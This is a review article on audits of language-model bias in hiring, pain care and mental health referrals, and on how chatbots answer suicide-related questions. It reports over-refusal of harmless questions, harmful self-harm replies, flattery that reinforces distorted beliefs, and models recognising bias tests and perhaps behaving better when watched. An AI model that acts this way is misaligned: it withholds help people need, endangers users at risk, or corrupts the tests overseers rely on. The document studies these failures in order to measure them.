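Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, because the study may be too small or too noisy to detect one. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin beforehand, then check whether the whole range of plausible values (here the 90% interval) lies inside it. If it does, they can rule out a difference as large as the margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the largest effects in the aid benchmark that they wanted to rule out: 0.090 rating points and 0.067 of a ranking position. The ranking margin is like moving an applicant one place in every 15 rankings. In hiring, they estimated that any difference between Black and White names was below 0.084 rating points and below 0.052 of a position, both within the margins.

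The bounds leave quite a lot open:

- They don't exclude effects smaller than the margins, such as the 0.047-point advantage for Black names.
- They don't cover rankings in lending and triage. The smallest differences the study could reliably detect there were 0.132 and 0.232 of a position, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed.
- They describe the average of five models, not each model separately.

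The margins also come from an earlier experiment rather than a judgement about how much unequal treatment is acceptable. The ranking result depends on 12,000 extra placements, which the researchers added after seeing that their first sample was too imprecise. They disclosed this and kept the extra data out of the 36 planned comparisons.

They also planted artificial differences in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero. The analysis can detect large biases, but the test provides little evidence that it can detect effects of the size in dispute.

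### List position and recognition of the test

An application's place in the list affected its rank about as much as the name on it did. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 of a position, or 0.094 in standardised units. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 in the same units, but the data can't establish that the effect of list position is larger. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically could therefore give some of them a small advantage unrelated to merit.

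Models also identified the undisguised tests as bias tests. In a new session, the researchers showed each model a request it had answered and asked what the request was for. Given a list of options, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for every undisguised set. Without the list, they described 89% of these sets that way.

Recognition matters because a model might behave better when it detects a test. In the undisguised sets, the models gave all four names the same rank every time. They also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those sets as fairness tests just as often. The models may have tied the applications because they detected a test or, more simply, because identical applications deserve equal ranks and the instructions allowed ties. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

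The disguise seems to have worked, although the result depends heavily on how the researchers asked. When models chose from the list of options, they identified 70% of the disguised sets as fairness tests. They gave the same answer for 74% of similar sets with no demographic difference, so the option probably suggested the answer. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised sets as fairness tests, and none of the applications they saw individually. This is mildly reassuring about the Gao study, which also showed one applicant at a time.

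Vohra and Ravikiran nearly produced a false finding. When they reworded the instructions, one version appeared to lower the ratings of applications with Black names by 0.32 points, but their schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

### How both audits can be right

Neither study found that recent models penalise applicants with Black names in short hiring decisions. The studies differ on whether these applicants get a small advantage, but both results could be correct.

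Sample size alone can't explain the difference. Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test could reliably detect a gap of about half a point, and the gap it found was only 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. But that figure averages five models, and Gao and colleagues found that models vary, with no clear gap in GPT-5.4 mini and 1.60 points in GLM-5.1. Only Qwen3.5 was in both studies. It favoured Black names by about one point in Gao and colleagues' callback results, and its hiring ratings in the other study leaned slightly the same way. The materials also differed, with thousands of real advertisements in one study and 12 hiring profiles in the other.

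The answer format may also matter. Marcuzzi and colleagues found much stronger stereotyping when models had to choose between two groups. Vohra and Ravikiran let models declare a tie, so their result doesn't show what happens when an employer demands a ranking without ties.

A model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o mini's estimates averaged $899 higher for men, even though it favoured women for interviews in the Gao study. However, the résumés also differed in wording, with words like "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the researchers separated these cues on 300 résumés, the name,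 title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

All these prompts are short and artificial. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring details led to gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. A small gap in a short prompt may therefore be larger in the hiring software that employers use.

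### When random variation hides bias

The newest models pose a different problem, because their decisions can change a lot from one run to the next. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score CVs from 0 to 100, with and without signs of gender, ethnicity or origin. These signs had no significant effect on either model's scores or rankings. But when the researchers ran unchanged CVs seven times, an average of 30% of GPT-6 Luna's top five candidates fell outside the top five in any one run, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

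A small bias would be hard to detect amid that much random variation. The same study found statistically significant effects in JEV, a specialised scoring model that barely varies between runs, although the largest was only 0.37 points out of 100. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore warn against reading the GPT-6 result as an absence of bias. The instability is itself unfair to applicants, since getting an interview may depend on which run the employer used.

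### Do associations predict decisions?

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's stereotyped word associations predicted its decisions when both tasks were in the same prompt. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this link with separate prompts, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. When asked to guess which people had attended prestigious schools and universities, seven of eight models gave significantly higher probabilities to elite surnames than to common ones. The difference ranged from 6 to 62 percentage points across all eight models.

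The models then scored applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. Changing the surname had almost no effect. For five models, the results ruled out a difference as large as a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent preference for elite names. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show more bias in their scores, although eight models are too few to rule out a link. The applications contained plenty of relevant evidence, which may have reduced the surname's influence. These results are a good reason not to treat a high score on a word test as proof of discrimination.

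### Dialect

A person's writing can also reveal their background. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and Standardized American English and asked them to judge the writers, without ever mentioning race. *Nature* published the final version the same year.

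The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Larger models were no better. Training on human feedback improved what models said about Black people when the prompt named them, but not how they judged the dialect. The gap between the two therefore grew, and a developer who tested only direct questions would have thought the training had worked.

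These results come from older models. The 2026 audits above don't update them because those audits signalled identity mainly through names and explicit labels, and a name is a weaker cue than a page of someone's writing. Current models may treat Black-sounding names fairly but still be biased against African American English, so repeating the dialect experiments on them would be more informative than another audit of names.

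### Pain treatment

Racial minorities in the United States receive less pain treatment than White patients, and a model trained on medical text might repeat the disparity. An early test, Q-Pain, found that treatment decisions by GPT-2 and GPT-3 differed by patients' race and gender. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used 50 of Q-Pain's clinician-written cases, plus six of their own, to test 17 newer models in 24 configurations, which varied in reasoning settings and, in one case, numerical precision. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, identified by a label or a name. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids.

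None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. When they corrected only within each model configuration, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients and all from prompts that stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

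The opioid results are less certain. On the Q-Pain cases, the study can rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points in how often patients were offered an opioid. On the six new cases, it can't rule out a difference of 20 points. Many models also offered opioids to nearly everyone, so any difference would be hard to detect. The recommended answer in all 50 Q-Pain cases is a low dose of an opioid, so these cases can't show whether models withhold opioids when they should.

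Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they repeated the same question. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer only slightly more often than repeating the question did. Audits that count changed answers are hard to interpret without this baseline. In an earlier study of emergency triage by the same researchers, changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Other researchers have found that clinical models change 2.5% to 23.7% of their decisions even when the input stays the same, so the lower triage figures might be noise.

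Using several names per group also kept the effect of one name from being mistaken for demographic bias. Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and it almost disappeared with the other, Todd Walsh.

The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose 6% of the time and another 93%. A hospital that checked only for demographic bias would miss this difference between models.

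### Emergency care and mental health referrals

A much larger medical audit by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had less reassuring results. The nine models it tested referred LGBTQIA+ patients for mental health assessment far more often than other patients with the same emergency. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

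The researchers later repeated the test on GPT-5, using 500 emergency cases, 32 identity labels and a version without a label. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so these figures may no longer apply to the models its users get.

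A model that recommends mental health screening for every gay patient treats sexual orientation as a symptom. The cases gave no clinical reason to screen these patients more than others, although screening can be useful and some LGBTQIA+ people do face stresses that affect their mental health. A patient who came in with a broken wrist and was referred for screening might reasonably conclude that the hospital saw their identity as a problem.

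The results probably differ from those of the pain audit because the studies used different questions and labels. Young and Matthews asked about pain, and the symptoms determined most of the rating. Omar and colleagues asked whether the patient needed a mental health assessment, which leaves more room for guesses about the patient's life. They tested sexual orientation, income and homelessness as well as race. Another triage study, which Young and Matthews review, found that a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race did not.

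According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, a study of ten models and 1,000 pain cases found that the models recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and also rated them as more likely to become addicted. A high addiction rating could count against a patient later, even though more pain relief may look like favourable treatment.

### Replies to people in distress

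Replies to someone in distress are harder to compare than decisions, which are numbers or categories, because two replies can be equally warm and still assume different things about the person. Early work looked at warmth. *Can AI Relate* (2024) examined GPT-4's replies to social media posts about mental health and found 2% to 15% less empathy towards Black posters, and 5% to 17% less towards Asian posters, than towards White posters or those of unknown race. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gave models a simulated user's age, culture and gender along with an emotional experience, and also found substantial variation. Replies to a woman from a Confucian culture drew more on her culture, while replies to a man from an English-speaking culture focused on solving the problem.

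Two 2026 studies found a subtler fault, in which models can treat a person's identity as the cause of their distress. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) took posts expressing suicidal ideation or other distress and varied the identity disclosed in them across 16 identity and control conditions. Six models often attributed the distress to hardship connected with the disclosed identity, without evidence from the post, especially when the identity was marginalised. These assumptions often appeared in otherwise empathetic replies, so a test that scored only warmth would miss them.

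*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found much the same for sexual orientation. The researchers wrote 50 questions in three versions, with no identity, a straight identity or an LGBTQIA+ identity, and asked each version three times. None of the disclosures made the model avoid the subject. When a user said they were straight, the model mentioned it briefly or not at all. When a lesbian described loneliness, negative thoughts and a recent hospital stay, the model made her identity part of the explanation. Another user disclosed only their gender, but the model responded as though they were bisexual and treated the whole problem as one of sexual identity.

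Misreading the cause of distress could harm someone at risk of suicide. A gay man whose partner has died, for example, may get a kind reply about coming out and have to correct it before he can talk about his grief. Models shouldn't ignore identity either, because people are sometimes describing rejection or discrimination. *CompAIssionate Other* sensibly suggests that a model should connect distress to identity only when the person's own account supports it. A paired test can check whether it does, if scorers assess the reply's assumptions as well as its kindness.

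### The shortage of evidence on sexual orientation

Researchers know far less about sexual orientation than about race and gender. None of the hiring experiments above varied it, nor did Young and Matthews. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* notes the same imbalance in medicine, where most studies of clinical tasks have focused on race and binary gender. Those that included LGBTQIA+ patients typically used cases unrelated to LGBTQIA+ health.

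A first name can suggest race and gender but not sexual orientation, so researchers usually state orientation outright. Models may respond differently to an explicit label than to an indirect cue, as they sometimes did with race. A finding about a patient labelled "gay" may therefore not apply to a man whose medical notes mention his husband, even though orientation would more often appear this way in the text a doctor's software processes.

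The results so far are worrying, particularly those on mental health referrals, but they come from few studies. One of the two studies on emotional support is based on only 450 replies. Studies also tend to group LGBTQIA+ people together, which can hide differences between, for example, bisexual women and gay men. A paired test for hiring would be easy to build with two versions of the same résumé, one listing volunteer work for an LGBTQIA+ charity and the other listing it for a different charity.

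## Clinicians' ratings of replies about suicide and self-harm

Clinicians are the obvious people to judge whether a reply to a person thinking about suicide is good. In some studies they grade the questions beforehand or write the scoring rules, and in others they rate the replies themselves.

### What clinical guidance asks of a reply

Clinical practice suggests that a chatbot should aim to notice the risk, ask about it, avoid supplying means of suicide or self-harm, offer help, and stay in the conversation.

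Even professionals find it hard to notice when someone is at risk of suicide or self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that clinicians combine what a person says with their circumstances and history, and that past attempts and self-injury are the most reliable predictors. Most chatbots have no access to that history. Some signs are also indirect, such as feeling like a burden or cut off from other people.

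*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* cites evidence that, in clinical settings, asking people about suicide doesn't induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, although many people worry that asking will plant the idea. A meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of trials also found that interventions that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. A common crisis framework called "question, persuade, refer" trains members of the public, not only professionals, to ask about suicide.

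The World Health Organization's guidelines advise against detailed descriptions of methods and recommend referring people to crisis services. But a phone number is only a small part of what clinicians mean by help. Clinicians and patients also write safety plans together, covering warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact, and how to make lethal means harder to reach. In a "warm handoff", the clinician connects the patient directly to the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals.

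The aims conflict in several ways. Refusing to answer a question about means may prevent harm, but it can also shut down the conversation just after someone has revealed that they are in danger. A safety plan has to mention means in order to restrict them, so a model that avoids the subject can't help with one. Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear a visit from the police or an involuntary hospital stay, and a quick referral to emergency services may confirm that fear. A model that treated every sign of risk as an emergency would also usually be wrong. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

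### Thirty questions at five levels of risk

In 2025 Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues published a test of the conflict between answering questions about suicide and withholding answers. They wrote 30 questions, and 13 clinicians (three psychiatrists and ten psychologists) rated each from 1 to 5. The clinicians judged how likely someone was to use a response to enable suicide rather than for another purpose, according to the wording of the scale in Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Based on the average ratings, four questions were very low risk, five low, ten medium, five high and six very high.

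The researchers then asked each of three models every question 100 times. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Two researchers coded the 9,000 replies as direct if they gave specific information that answered the question, and nondirect if they deflected, generalised or refused.

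A model that followed the clinicians' judgement would answer the low-risk questions and decline the high-risk ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini always declined the very-high-risk questions. Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question, while Gemini answered them only 25% of the time.

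Between these extremes, response rates did not consistently fall as risk rose. ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. Claude answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT also tended not to answer some low-risk requests for support. When it referred people to a helpline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988, the current American one.

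The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study of veterans' cases in which chatbots underestimated the risk for the most acute patients and overestimated it for the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every patient.

McBain and colleagues acknowledged that their panel was a small convenience sample and that other experts might have graded the questions differently. A chatbot might refuse to answer a question because it contains a word like "firearm", without recognizing the risk.

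### The same questions in 2026

Two teams have since repeated the test on newer models. In January 2026, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, in *Beyond Simulations*, put the 30 questions to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which sells Ash, so they had a commercial interest in the comparison. The team collected 12,000 replies and used GPT-4o to code them.

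The three GPT models answered every very-low-risk question and 89% to 93% of the low-risk ones. The table gives the share of direct answers at the higher risk levels.

| Risk level | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| High | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave direct answers less often at each step up in risk, as the clinicians' ratings imply they should. GPT-5.1 still answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. Nearly all of its direct answers at the highest risk level came from one question, which it answered 81% of the time. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-5, so later versions aren't necessarily more cautious.

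Ash gave far fewer direct answers to high-risk questions, but it also directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions and 27% of the low-risk ones. By McBain and colleagues' standard, it failed at the low-risk end of the scale. A mental health app may have good reason to ask why somebody wants to know before it answers, but then a low rate of direct answers reflects a product choice and is weak evidence about the app's safety.

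The paper's abstract blurs this point. It reports that Ash was less likely to produce harmful content, and the figures it gives include the overall rates of direct answers, 11.27% for Ash and 54.4% for GPT-5. A correct answer to a harmless question about statistics therefore counts against GPT-5. (The paper also covers 20,000 real conversations with Ash, which are a different kind of evidence.)

In March 2026, the RAND-led team repeated its test on five newer models and collected 30,000 replies (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*). The team queried each model through the company's public chatbot and through the application programming interface (API) that other companies use to build their own products. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

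| Model | Very high risk, public chatbot | Very high risk, API | High risk, public chatbot | High risk, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 6% | 0% | 41% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 48% | 61% | 95% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 16% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 17% | 38% | 80% |

Claude's public chatbot never answered a very-high-risk question, but the model behind it answered almost half the time through the API. Companies add instructions and filters to their public products, and these seem to account for much of the chatbot's caution. People who use the same model in a game or a homework app may not get that protection. The API figures are probably close to a worst case, since the researchers supplied no system prompt and most developers would.

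With or without those additions, the models gave almost no direct answers to three of the six very-high-risk questions. The other three accounted for 878 of the 881 direct answers. But the 2024 test also used APIs, and no model then answered any of the six. At least on these questions, some newer models are less cautious than their predecessors.

### Why a direct answer is a crude measure

Cantor and colleagues describe directness as a coarse proxy for safety, and their results show why. Overall, the public chatbots gave direct answers 62% of the time, compared with 77% for the APIs. Some of the questions were requests for support, where a direct answer means advice and a place to get help. The public chatbots answered 72% of those directly, compared with 91% for the APIs. In 200 attempts, Grok's chatbot never directly answered two of these requests. In the overall rate, such responses make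 the chatbot look safer, even though they didn't give the help requested.

The difference between the categories can also be small. In the paper's examples, a reply that urges the person to call a helpline counts as direct, while one that declines to help and then points to a crisis organisation counts as nondirect. Both give the person much the same information, though the second may feel like a rejection.

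The measure also doesn't record what an answer contained, so a general fact from a public health report counts the same as information a person could act on. About two thirds of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions included a referral to crisis services or a professional.

Nondirect replies vary just as much. A flat refusal and a warm message asking whether the person is safe both count as nondirect, but the refusal meets only one of the five clinical aims. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that chatbots may have overcorrected towards caution.

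The measure's advantage is that people can apply it consistently. Cantor and colleagues' two human coders agreed on 97% of a sample of replies, and their automated coder matched the human verdict on 96%. Agreement is much lower in studies where raters judge whether a reply was good.

### Scoring replies by type of crisis

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, tried to score the quality of replies. Their team, which included psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental health problems, defined six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, substance abuse (including withdrawal) and risky behaviour. A seventh label covered messages with no sign of crisis. For each kind of crisis, they described what would make a reply harmful, insufficient or exemplary, on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully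 appropriate).

The research team drew 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets and used GPT-4o mini to label them. It labelled about 60% as showing no crisis, 380 as showing suicidal ideation and 139 as showing self-harm. Five models then answered each message three times, without any earlier conversation, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies on the team's scale.

| Model | Mean score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
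|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

The most serious problem is harmful replies, and the mean scores don't show how common they were. Grok had a better mean score than GPT-4o mini but produced harmful replies six times as often. About 73 of Grok's 417 replies to self-harm messages (17.51%) were harmful. Suicidal ideation was the next weakest category, where 6.40% of Grok's replies and 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's were harmful. Most models did best on anxiety and substance abuse. The results for violent thoughts and risk-taking are less reliable because there were only about 20 messages of each kind.

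GPT-4o mini's average was low for a different reason. It often answered disclosures of suicidal thoughts with a stock apology, a statement that it couldn't provide the help the person needed, and a suggestion to see a professional. These replies typically scored 3. Of its replies about suicidal ideation, 27% fell in the middle of the scale, a far larger share than for the other models. Harmful replies from Grok and Llama typically opened with a short warning but then gave the dangerous information.

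All five models had difficulty when the danger was implicit, such as when someone asked for information without saying why. Models could label such a message as a sign of crisis and still answer it as an ordinary factual question. Better detection alone wouldn't fix this, because the model also has to use what it detects when writing the reply.

GPT-4o mini scored its own replies lowest, so bias in its own favour can't explain the ranking. Its accuracy is a bigger concern, because on a sample that two human experts also scored, it came within one point of their ratings 84% of the time, while the experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time. An error rate that high could obscure the difference between 0.26% and 0.51%, but it's unlikely to account for Grok's results on self-harm.

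### Withdrawal as signs of risk accumulate

In July 2025 Judd and colleagues recruited 43 clinicians and trainees to test whether OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps supporting someone throughout a conversation. Ratings of directness or of single replies can't show this. They built five fictional clients from seven known risk factors, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past self-injury. Each clinician played a client, disclosing one factor per message in their own words. After each of the model's 829 replies, the clinician marked whether it recognised the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, named a specific resource, and invited them to keep talking.

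The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged people to seek support. It named a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited the person to keep talking in only 14%. As a conversation went on, the model became more likely to recognize risk but less likely to make this invitation. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message.

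Judd and colleagues class this withdrawal as a hazard in itself. People often turn to chatbots to talk without stigma, and if the chatbot seems to pull back after a disclosure, they may take it as the rejection they were trying to avoid. Research on stigma links such experiences with deeper depression, distrust and lower take-up of treatment. The withdrawal is also easy to miss, because nearly every reply would pass a checklist that covered only sympathy and encouragement to seek help.

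The study covered one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. It didn't measure how users felt, and the stigma research concerns reactions from other people. More importantly, each message added one risk factor, so the conversation always got longer as the number of disclosures rose. The model may issue fewer invitations in any long conversation. Equally long conversations about something harmless would help test this.

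But there is also a reasonable worry that a chatbot that keeps inviting people to talk could replace human help. One of the other tests that Stamatis and colleagues repeated penalizes a model for suggesting ways to continue a conversation about self-harm. The two standards may be compatible, since offering more information about a dangerous request is very different from asking someone how they are coping. However, a scoring rule based only on whether the model offers to continue would treat both replies the same way.

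### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians agree quite well on whether a reply contains a particular element. When Judd and colleagues reanalysed ratings from an earlier study that used the same five-part checklist, average agreement was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging the person's message is harder. In a study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, when one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time.

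Clinicians agreed least when they rated quality. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 replies on eight factors. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

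Each psychiatrist had a coherent view of how much risk to tolerate and how directive a model should be, so their disagreements weren't due to carelessness. Some scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Averaging the scores doesn't resolve these differences. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 because it sends the person straight to emergency care and another gives it 3 because it cuts the conversation short, the average of 4 represents neither opinion. Recruiting more psychiatrists would only make the average more precise.

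OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies in 2025. The Star (2025) reports that the experts who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That sounds respectable, but raw agreement includes agreement by luck. Suppose two raters each approve 80% of replies at random. They would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time without reading anything. A standard correction for this, known as kappa, is

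kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 74% observed agreement and 68% chance agreement, kappa would be (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If the raters approved only half the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.48. Observed agreement of 74% can therefore mean poor or moderate agreement beyond chance, depending on how many replies the raters approved.

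According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of ChatGPT's suicide-related replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%. The increase is good evidence of improvement by that standard, but the 91% is harder to interpret because an expert with different views might have approved noticeably more or fewer replies. A company could make such a figure more useful by publishing the range across its experts, along with separate rates for things they can agree on, such as whether a reply gave information about means of self-harm or invited the person to keep talking.

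Using a model to score replies doesn't remove the disagreement, and it can add bias. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) validated VERA-MH, a test that uses simulated conversations. In the most common mismatch, GPT-4o marked a reply as potentially very harmful and a clinician marked it as best practice. On a different task, models tended to be too lenient. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* compared three models, including GPT-4o, with expert suicidologists on 48 replies to suicidal people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the replies in almost the same order as the experts (a correlation of 0.96), but it scored 39 of the 48 higher than they did. A developer who used it to decide which replies were good enough could have approved some that the experts would have rejected.

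## Simulated conversations with users at risk

A reply can be acceptable by itself but wrong for the conversation. If someone asks for help with a loving letter to their sister, most raters would approve of a model that writes it. But the letter may be a farewell note if the same person said ten messages earlier that their family would be better off without them. A test that shows the model only the request can't measure whether it would connect the request to the earlier message.

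*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply that is safe once can become harmful if a chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the risk.

Fixed questions also become less useful once developers train models on them, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes. Human role-players avoid this problem, but they are slow and expensive, and Belli and colleagues think asking people to pretend to be users at risk raises ethical questions. Many researchers therefore use simulated users.

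### How the tests work

Most of these tests follow the same steps:

1. Researchers write a persona, which describes a person's circumstances, symptoms, level of risk and openness about it.
2. The simulated user receives the persona and writes messages as that person.
3. The tested model replies, and the two take turns until they reach a limit or the simulated user leaves.
4. A model judge reads the transcript and scores it against a standard that clinicians helped to write.
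5. Clinicians rate some of the same transcripts, so that the researchers can compare their scores with the judge's and find out whether the user seemed real.

A bad score can come from an unconvincing simulated user or a mistake by the judge, as well as from the tested model's responses.

### VERA-MH

VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. Its current version has 100 personas: 30 at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk, who serve as controls. The developers assigned other characteristics at random, including age, gender, money worries, isolation and access to care. They left out race and withheld the personas' names from the model playing the user, because a model told to play a member of a particular group may play a stereotype. As a result, VERA-MH can't show whether a chatbot responds worse to suicidal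 people of one race than of another.

The standard has five parts: a chatbot should detect possible risk, ask about it, guide the person to human care, be supportive, and respect the limits of what an AI system can do. For each part, the judge works through a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, up to 35 in all, starting with the most serious faults. The first fault it finds determines whether that part is rated "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". If it finds none, the rating is "best practice". Developers can therefore see which fault caused a bad rating. They couldn't do this with an earlier version, which gave the judge the whole standard at once. However, a chatbot with one serious fault gets the same rating as a chatbot with several.

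*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* validated an earlier version with ten personas. It simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians from a pool of six rated each one. Agreement among the clinicians, corrected for chance, was 0.77. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

These figures are much higher than the 0.09 to 0.30 among the three psychiatrists who scored replies for quality. Narrow questions probably explain much of the difference, but the six clinicians also trained together, received feedback after every 30 conversations, and all worked for Spring Health. The study shows that trained colleagues can apply this standard consistently, though clinicians elsewhere might want a different one.

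The judges also missed some serious failures. The clinicians, by majority, identified 106 ratings with high potential for harm. Of the four models tried as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the fewest, 82 (77%), and GPT-5.2 caught the most, 90 (85%).

The chatbots usually noticed risk but often failed to follow it up. Clinicians recorded a failure to notice risk in only 1.5% of their ratings, but a failure to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger in 53%. In 15%, the chatbot gave no valid 24-hour crisis service, and in 3.7% it shared information about possible methods. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that chatbots in research from October similarly spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer people to help.

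### When validation does harm

SIM-VAIL tests for a subtler problem, in which replies that would comfort most people make a particular person worse. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues first described the test in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026 as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*.

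The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as confirmation of a belief, permission to do something risky, or an exclusive relationship. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A model judge scored every exchange from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including enabling self-harm, flattery, reinforcing distorted beliefs, encouraging dependence and romanticising illness.

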